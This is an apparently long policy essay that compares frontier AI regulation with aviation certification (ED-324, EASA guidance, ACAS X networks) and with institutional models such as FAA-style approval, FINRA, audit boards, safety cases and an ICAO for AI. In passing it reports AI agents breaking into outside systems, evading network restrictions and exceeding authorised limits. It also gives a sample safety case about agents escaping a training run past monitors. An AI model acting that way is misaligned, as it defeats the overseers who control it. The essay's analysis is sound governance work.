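AI companies did stop valuable work in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training intended for deployed models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

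These pauses were costly, but they came only after both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working safety culture. The company had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI changed a commercial decision because of a test before release, which it did not do when expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o in 2025.

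Other events suggest the opposite. OpenAI had not applied its existing monitoring to the evaluation that led to the July attack. On 20 September, after OpenAI had resumed training, an agent got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause. NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned the same month and warned that AI could kill all humans. His resignation shows that at least one insider thought the danger serious enough to leave, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic generally treats objections.

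The companies can evidently stop when their leaders are alarmed. But in each case, the people who ordered the pause could also end it, and they are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to halt releases without being overruled by those leaders. They would also require companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the release.

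### Whether culture follows regulation

The history of American submarines suggests that an authority can impose strict rules without waiting for a good safety culture to form. After USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented evidence that the hull and related systems will keep water out. A culture of following the rules then developed around the programme. The Navy has since lost only one submarine, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. Kroll and colleagues relate that the Navy had cut safety work from *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner, although the cause of the sinking remains disputed.

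Studies of AI companies partly support the same order. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and often traced their knowledge to EU privacy law. Across the industry, work that once depended on individual volunteers had become more formal. Companies had created specialist jobs, and some now counted good documentation towards performance targets.

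But in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing without providing enough support or expert staff. Companies can therefore respond to a law by creating a role without giving the person in it any influence. The review also can't show that regulation caused the improvements, since companies were responding to public criticism at the same time. Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, and much of the research concerns fairness and transparency rather than catastrophic risks. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.

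Martelaro and colleagues' finding about regulated industries has a similar weakness. Governments tend to regulate industries that are already obviously dangerous, and engineers in those industries might have analysed hazards without regulation. Aviation's history gives some support to both explanations. Federal regulation came half a century before DO-178, but industry engineers helped write that standard before software had caused a disaster.

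Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something a company can install. An authority can't order researchers to care about safety, and Boeing's experience suggests that even a strict law may not make employees feel safe to speak up. But an authority can require a developer to name the people who may halt a training run, protect their pay and jobs, and report every time a manager overrules them.

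## Learning from attempts to certify machine learning in aircraft and machinery

Frontier AI has weaker institutions than avionics, and its technology is harder to specify and test, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. Machine learning in aircraft is a better test because only the technology is new, while the regulators, manufacturers, accident investigators and safety engineers are already in place. If they could certify a neural network as readily as ordinary code, weak institutions would be the main obstacle for frontier AI, but if they can't, frontier AI will need more than better institutions.

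The test is imperfect. Aircraft manufacturers can keep selling aircraft without machine learning, so slow progress may partly reflect a lack of urgency.

### Seven years on a first standard

In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, set up a joint committee on AI. Its members come from companies, authorities and universities. The committee is writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

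The committee first worked out why existing standards were not enough. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, explains that a machine-learning model gets its design from data, so people can't directly understand that design or trace it to what the system is supposed to do.

EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, also describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. This is misleading for most of the networks under discussion, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input.

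The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter as the new target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. The committee has now spent longer on this first issue than another committee spent writing all of DO-178C, which has a much broader scope.

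EASA has been writing its own guidance in parallel. Its concept papers describe what it expects to ask of applicants, but they are not binding. EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels according to its relationship with the human user:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without supporting a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight.
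- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels are separate from design assurance levels (DALs), which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice in an emergency could be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance records.

The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The proposed third issue, published in June 2026, adds Level 3, symbolic AI, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards (EASA (2026)).

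Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice refers to the draft of ED-324, which the committee hopes authorities will eventually accept as a means of compliance, as they do DO-178C. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

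The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of the guidance, the roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service and needs more oversight. The review describes regulatory efforts as fragmented and exploratory. That description is fair, though the American and European plans both build on existing certification instead of replacing it.

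### What the draft rules ask for

For example, the draft rules would place five restrictions on a camera system that reads runway signs and warns the crew if they are about to take a wrong turn.

The company would first define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the network has to work. It might include daylight, light rain, taxiing speeds, standard signs and a range of viewing angles. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this domain also guides the choice and preparation of training data. The paper's 2025 preprint notes that EASA requires such definitions but gives developers no further guidance on how to write them.

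The data would then have to represent that domain. If the domain includes rain, the company needs enough correctly labeled pictures of wet signs. It also needs to keep some pictures out of training so that it can test the network on signs that weren't in the training data.

The third requirement is learning assurance, a planned process for checking the data, the training and the trained model. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements broken down on one side and tests building back up on the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W:

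1. Engineers derive requirements for the network and its data from the requirements for the whole system.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They train the model and verify the results against the requirements.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.
5. They test it as part of the complete system.

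ED-324 would also require the model to be fixed before approval. Its first issue covers only models that are trained in advance on labelled examples and do not adapt in service. The company could retrain the network on new pictures, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining raises its own certification questions.

Finally, the first issue of ED-324 limits how critical the function can be. Engineers still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use ED-324 if the result is above DAL C. On an airliner, this excludes software that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure. It excludes less on some small aircraft, where EUROCAE notes that even a catastrophic failure may require only DAL C.

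The committee treats the model and the data processing around it as a single "machine learning constituent" inside an otherwise conventional system, so most existing standards can stay as they are. But SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is a fundamental change. DO-178C sets no acceptable failure rate for software, whereas a sign reader will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to decide how often is acceptable. Testers may be able to measure that rate with useful confidence at DAL C, but at DAL A this would again take billions of hours of testing.

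### A collision-avoidance network with a table of its mistakes

The best-documented proposals avoid relying on an error rate by giving the network a very narrow task. The designers of ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, calculated in advance the best advice to give pilots in each type of encounter and stored it in a table. A cut-down version of the table still needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

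In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tested a five-step method for catching those errors. They used simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and another that advises climbs and descents.

1. Start with a table that gives the right advice at every point on a grid of encounters. For climbs and descents, each point combines the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.
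2. Train small networks to reproduce the table.
3. Run the networks on every grid point and compare their answers with the table.
4. Store the right answer for each mistake in a smaller table.
5. In flight, round the encounter to the nearest grid point and look in the smaller table. If the point is there, use the stored answer, and otherwise ask the network.

The table below gives the results. The numbers of weights and stored mistakes follow from the published sizes and percentages.

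| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Size of each | 3 hidden layers of 100 nodes | 5 hidden layers of 100 nodes |
| Weights in all networks | About 844,000 | About 376,000 |
| Possible advice | 5 options | 9 options |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network's answer correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
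| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The climb and descent networks alone would give the wrong answer at about one grid point in 45, but adding the smaller table makes the system correct at every grid point. Better training only shortens that table, so even a system with a poor network would be safe at the grid points if the computer had enough memory to list the network's mistakes.

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data. They wanted the networks to memorise the grid, since it contains every input the networks will ever receive. Testing on training data is normally invalid, because a network can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones.

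They then compared the result with EASA's objectives. Under one objective, developers must quantify how well a model's performance will carry over to new data. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks, but a complete check of the grid makes an estimate unnecessary. Under others, developers must verify the model against its requirements, which in this case are the original table. This evidence is much stronger than developers could provide for most machine-learning systems.

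The method's guarantee applies only to the grid points, and the advice for an encounter halfway between two points may not be the best for either aircraft's real position. The original systems interpolated between points instead. An earlier version from 2021 used neural-network proofs to cover continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues also fixed both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second when they tested turns. A full version would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network instead of 53,792. They measured response times on a powerful workstation, not on avionics hardware.

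No authority has approved the system. Christensen and colleagues don't assign it a DAL, but they say that wrong advice could have catastrophic results. If a hazard assessment for an airliner rated wrong advice as hazardous or worse, developers could not use the first issue of ED-324, however thoroughly they had checked the network.

The example works because somebody had calculated the right answer for every encounter. The network only compresses those answers, so the hardest part of the safety argument doesn't involve machine learning. Even a sign reader is harder to certify, because no table lists every picture of a sign that a camera might take.

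### Rules for machinery and cars

Functional safety engineers have reached a similar position. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, is more permissive. It contains no requirements but gives engineers two ways to classify a system.

The first concerns the technology. Class I systems are simple enough for existing standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II systems, but engineers can identify extra properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III systems, nobody knows which properties and methods would do that.

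The second concerns how engineers use the AI:

- At level A, it is part of a running safety function, such as a camera network that stops a robot when a person comes too close.
- At level B, engineers use it only to develop a safety function.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. An AI that plans the robot's movements might trigger emergency stops more often, for example.
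- At level D, engineers have separated it so well that it can't affect the safety function.

ISO and IEC committees have been turning this report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. The car industry has ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification published in December 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the data throughout its life, build an assurance argument and monitor vehicles on the road. It doesn't set a single acceptable error rate for all functions.

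*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had raised a basic objection to this kind of extension years earlier: the car standard expects a complete specification for each component, but a training set is only a sample of what the component might encounter. Developers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. The newer documents call for better data and more careful arguments, but the specification is still incomplete.

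Bloomfield and Rushby go further and would rely on conventional guards instead of the AI component. TR 5469 allows this at levels C and D, where a light curtain or a mechanical stop can protect people whatever the AI does. Level A depends on the claim that engineers can identify the right properties for a Class II network and show that those properties make it safe. The same inference from good practice to safety remains unproven for DO-178C, and neural networks have a much shorter record than the software that standard covers.

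### How far this is from a frontier model

A frontier model differs from the collision-avoidance networks in almost every respect that made them easy to check.

| | Collision-avoidance networks | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 1.2 million in total | Around a trillion in the largest published models |
| Inputs | A few numbers | Any text, often with images and files |
| Outputs | One of five or nine pieces of advice | Any text or code, and actions through tools |
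| Right answer | Known for every grid point | Often unknown or disputed |
| Updates | New weights need a new check | New versions every few months |
| Learning after approval | None | Weights usually fixed, but memory, tools and documents change behaviour |

Size is not the only problem. Suppose a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible prompts only ten tokens long is:

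100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

No computer could check them all, and there is no table of right answers to compare them with. Even a much smaller general-purpose model would have these problems.

The last row is easy to misread, because a frontier AI agent's behaviour can change in service even when its model's weights don't. An agent that saves notes about earlier tasks can behave differently next week, and so can one with access to a new database. A developer could still truthfully tell an authority that its model doesn't learn in service, because using it does not normally change its weights. Fixing the weights fixes the behaviour of an aircraft component, but for a frontier model an authority would also have to fix or limit what surrounds it, such as saved notes and access to databases.

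General-purpose models can still enter aviation indirectly, as engineering tools. EASA says AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft code or tests for a flight computer, provided the usual process checked the result. The approval would apply to the checked product, and nobody would have to certify the model. At EASA's September conference, one of ten finalists in an aviation AI competition was a tool to help engineers with certification.

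### Extension or exclusion

The optimistic reading is that mature institutions are doing what they did with software in the 1980s, starting with simple, less critical uses and extending the rules as they learn. EASA has extended its guidance from assistance and cooperation to advanced automation in little over two years, and its September conference included research on large language models. The ED-324 committee plans a second issue covering more techniques and expects to finish a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027. That report matters for frontier AI because developers use reinforcement learning to train their leading models.

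On a skeptical reading, these institutions manage machine learning by excluding whatever makes a model general. The operational domain excludes unexpected tasks, fixed weights exclude learning in service, and the limit at DAL C excludes most functions whose failure could destroy an airliner. This leaves a component that does one job inside a system that engineers already understand.

For now, the evidence favours the skeptics. The assurance methods depend on the exclusions, so these are more than a temporary precaution. Engineers can't judge whether data is representative until they have defined a domain, and a test result is weak evidence about a model that has since changed. Seven years of work with experienced regulators and accountable manufacturers have not removed those limits, so the technology would restrict what an authority could certify even if frontier AI had aviation's institutions.

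But institutions matter too. Aviation can limit machine learning to a narrow role only as long as its regulators can refuse to approve other uses. A frontier AI authority without that power could write the same limits into a standard, but developers could still release models that exceeded them.

The skeptics' case would be much weaker if an authority approved a network for an airliner function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, without a complete table of right answers or a conventional guard to catch the network's mistakes. Approval of another small network at DAL C would be useful progress for aviation, but it would be little evidence that anyone can certify a general-purpose model.

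## Choosing which regulatory model to borrow

Aviation authorities have so far accommodated only small, fixed machine-learning components, and nobody seriously proposes putting a frontier model through DO-178C. Most of the 2026 proposals instead borrow an institution from aviation, finance or accounting and leave the technical requirements for later. Several come from companies that would have to comply with them. The proposals depend on different conditions, so a government choosing between them needs to know which conditions it can supply.

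### Approval on the FAA's model

Until 2026, Dario Amodei mainly supported transparency laws, because he thought that detailed rules written before the risks were clear would probably miss the worst ones. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and called for an agency like the FAA. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

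Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would work like this:

1. The rules cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
2. The developer tests its models for the four risks and publishes a risk report at least every six months.
3. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report, gets access to the most capable models, and publishes a review that states any disagreement.
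4. A government agency looks for four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
5. If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

This is looser than the comparison with the FAA suggests, because the framework ties the outside review to a report issued every six months, and a release can go ahead unless the agency acts. Anthropic also presents the blocking power as one option among several and says governments could start with something lighter. The company would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in limiting the agency's discretion.

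The plan depends on competent evaluators and on tests that can reveal the four risks. Anthropic concedes that no mature group of independent evaluators exists, but would give developers only six months after the law passes to engage an evaluator.

The most serious objection is that an agency that can block a model can also punish a company the president dislikes. The framework could guard against this by letting the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk, and by requiring it to ask a court for each remedy and to treat equally capable models alike. Courts could then correct an unfair refusal, but they would be less useful when the agency went easy on a favoured company, since that company would have no reason to sue.

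Amodei himself doubts that the aircraft comparison will last. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon. Governments restrict who may hold plutonium, and they count and guard it, rather than certifying it as safe for general sale. Similar controls on AI would have to cover the weights and the computing power long before anyone asked to release a model. Amodei doesn't specify these measures because he thinks it's too early to design them. A country could therefore spend years building an approval agency and soon have to change its role, although either role would require the same technical staff.

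### OpenAI's blueprint and the missing measurements

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also from June 2026, would require a federal evaluation before a model is released. But the evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would cause little delay.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan found that the blueprint's main requirements rely on agreed evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and of self-improving AI, and certified assessors, none of which exist yet. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, though several provisions depend on it. Khan points out that American officials still have no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident,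 four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports.

Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state AI laws in a day, while the federal methods meant to replace them could take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might be bound by neither. Her paper covers only OpenAI's plan, but any plan that relies on testing has the same gap. A committee can start work before its methods are mature, as DO-178's did, but that doesn't justify a government removing existing protections before the new methods are ready.

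### A self-regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model above a certain score as "frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would update its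 tests about every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

Google and its rivals would be paying for the body that examined them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI nonetheless responded warmly, as did David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes licensing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped to develop a version that the SEC would supervise. Part of the appeal is that an industry-funded body could pay market wages, free of the limits on government salaries.

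FINRA's record shows the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Kahn quotes a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it's still surprising that FINRA didn't label any firms.

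*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, draws a comparison with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the people who define what "safe" means. Two of its three authors are former federal officials who worked on AI.

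Defenders reply that companies influence every kind of regulator. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a supervised body would replace private lobbying with a public process in which government has a formal role. This argument has some merit. Aircraft manufacturers helped to write DO-178C without making it lenient, partly because the FAA could have declined to accept it.

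But the supervision may not happen. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies were planning their own body without government oversight, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. The body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had said how it would enforce them. It would still have the industry funding that critics object to, without the public supervisor that was supposed to make that funding acceptable. Without such a supervisor, an agreement among competitors to slow down might also break competition law.

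Adding strong supervision creates a different problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that Congress can't give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised. The more power the body has over unwilling companies, the more closely officials must supervise it, which brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that refused a model might similarly have to wait for a federal agency to agree.

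### A standards board with auditors

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks any plan that gives a federal official final authority has a fatal weakness. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That would include the agency supervising a FINRA for AI.

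He prefers the model used in accounting. In 1973, professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee became more independent, so in 2001 it was replaced by a new board. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

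An AI board would likewise write requirements for developers, and independent auditors would check whether each developer had met them. Gadinis argues that much of the material already exists in companies' safety frameworks, system cards and internal reviews, but that outside checks are missing. He has a forthcoming book on how companies govern themselves, so he may be inclined to favor these internal procedures. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argued earlier that AI needs a board because fixed standards go out of date quickly and contradict one another.

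The accounting model depends less on the science of testing than the FAA's does, but it relies heavily on process evidence and shares its weaknesses. Accountants also agree on what to measure more than AI evaluators do. Even so, auditors have failed badly when they wanted to keep a client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect auditors.

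The model still depends on government. Companies publish audited accounts because securities law requires it, and the London committee reformed because it wanted something from the SEC. A board for AI would need a law making its audits compulsory. Gadinis could fairly answer that the model is still an improvement, because a president could weaken enforcement of the standard but could not rewrite it to suit a particular company.

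The White House Accord has auditors but no such standard. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of letting each company choose its own auditor without government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from picking lenient ones.

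### Watching the model in use

In aviation, a safety management system is a company's organised way of finding hazards in its own operations. A senior executive is accountable for it. Staff report problems, managers decide which ones matter and what to change, and somebody checks whether the change worked. The FAA has required American airlines to have one since 2018 and extended the requirement to many manufacturers in 2024. The system supplements certification by catching problems that nobody foresaw when the authority approved the design.

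Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants an "AI Safety Management System" that would shift most of the effort to the period after release. His paper *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) doesn't mention aviation, but its reasoning fits that field. He argues that nobody can test a model with a tool that hasn't been invented yet, so independent assessors should keep watching what the model does in real use. In his view, the law should punish harmful conduct and protect companies that monitor their systems honestly, disclose incidents and fix them quickly.

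Stoica is a co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which evaluates AI models, and of Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for building and running them. Continuous evaluation would create work for Arena, and lighter approval rules would suit Databricks and Anyscale.

His approach doesn't need a bounded function or mature tests, which makes it the easiest to start. But it needs someone who can see what the model is doing and act in time. No one can monitor copies of an open-weight model on private computers, and even closed models can do damage unnoticed, as Anthropic's did for months. The comparison with people is also limited in an important way, because a model that does harm can have a million copies with the same inclination running at once, unlike a person who commits a crime.

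Stoica can reply that he would keep testing and certification as a baseline. That helps, but nearly all the protection against a pandemic or a permanent escape from human control would have to come from that baseline. Relying on existing law would likewise add little protection against these catastrophes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that AI companies are already subject to product liability and other longstanding laws. Those laws can make a company pay for ordinary damage, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

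### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues (2024), proposed using safety cases in regulation and in companies' own decisions. In a safety case, the developer divides its main claim into smaller ones and provides evidence for each.

Suppose the main claim is that no agent in a training run can break into an outside computer. The case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
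|---|---|---|
| The agents have no route to the internet | Engineers tried to get out and failed | Someone opens a connection after the test |
| Staff would notice an attempt in time | Planted attempts set off alerts within minutes | The agents use a method that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Staff would stop the run | Records of drills, and a named person with the authority to stop it | That person doesn't understand the alert |

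The third column is the most useful because it shows a reviewer where to look. A case like this would have required somebody to check the open connection behind Anthropic's breaches.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. These would help cover the period before release, which most approval schemes miss. But OpenAI would be making the case for its own runs, and it earns nothing from a run it cancels.

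Critics from safety engineering think AI developers have borrowed the form of safety cases without enough of the discipline. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases that rely on tests of the finished model on these grounds. Habli, a co-author, also helped to write the BIG Argument, another approach to AI safety cases, so he has a stake in how developers write them. A safety case for a training run partly meets the criticism, because it must be written before there is a finished model to test.

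A more basic danger is that people write the safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had missed the fire hazard. This was a bad case with poor reviewers, which shows that the method needs examiners who can reject a well-presented argument, and frontier AI has few of them.

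### An ICAO for AI

National rules can't reach a developer that works and sells elsewhere. Aviation had the same problem, and governments dealt with it by creating the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. Regroup Playbook, a newsletter that favours a role for the UN in AI, recounts how more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944. The Americans wanted open competition and the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The countries never fully settled this and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

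ICAO still works this way. It maintains standards in 19 annexes to the treaty, and each country enforces them through its own regulator. In an AI version, countries would agree on tests, definitions and incident reports, and leave disputes over chips and markets to other negotiations. Regroup Playbook favours this model over that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's leaders have suggested, because software is much easier to copy than uranium. This is true of finished models, but training a frontier model still takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

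ICAO's standards have force because countries can restrict airlines from countries that don't meet them. In 2021, the FAA found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of the standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until 2023. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in TechCentral that comparable international bodies in banking succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. A country could similarly bar foreign models that fail the tests from its cloud services and businesses. But this wouldn't restrict a model that a government built for its own use, just as ICAO's rules don't apply to military aircraft.

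There is some international interest in common standards for AI. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In November, Canada joined five other countries and ten companies in pledging to follow common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Soviet Union also stayed away from the Chicago conference and didn't join ICAO until 1970, but the United States, which dominated aircraft production, took part from the start.

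### The cost to newcomers

Any of these models could protect companies that are already ahead. Khan warns that audits and evaluations act as a "tollbooth" when a startup reaches the frontier. How much that matters depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

Under Anthropic's thresholds, the audit fee would hardly matter. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit costs up to $600,000, about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. Even a much deeper audit, at several million dollars a year, would come to around 1%. A long delay before release could cost much more.

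Hassabis would set the threshold by capability, so a small company with an unusually capable model would have to go through the same tests as Google. Anthropic's rules would exempt that company, however dangerous its model was. A government therefore can't fully protect both newcomers and the public with a threshold alone. It could cover every dangerous model and have large developers pay for small developers' tests, which the industry funding Hassabis proposes would make fairly easy.

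### What each model presupposes

A government could combine several of these regulatory models. For example, it could require a safety case before training, have auditors check it against a board's standard, give an agency the power to refuse the release, and monitor the AI model afterwards. Each part would still need its own conditions. In the table, "essential" means that the regulatory model could not do its main job without the condition. The ratings are rough judgements.

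| Condition | FAA-style approval | FINRA-style body | Board and auditors | Safety management system | Safety cases | ICAO-style coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that can refuse | Essential | Essential once testing is compulsory | Helpful, but a law must require the audits | Helpful, mainly to stop a model in use | Essential, or nobody can reject a bad case | Essential in each country |
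| Competent examiners | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential in each country |
| One company answers for the whole | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential, and it must be able to see the model in use | Essential | Helpful |
| Bounded function | Partly replaced by a list of risks | Partly replaced by a list of risks | Helpful | Helpful | Essential, at least for the stated setting | Helpful |
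| Workable verification | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Essential for shared tests |
| Credible process evidence | Essential where tests fall short | Helpful | Essential | Helpful | Essential where tests fall short | Helpful |
| Accident and incident record | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Helpful | Essential for shared lessons |
| Safety profession | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Essential | Essential | Helpful |
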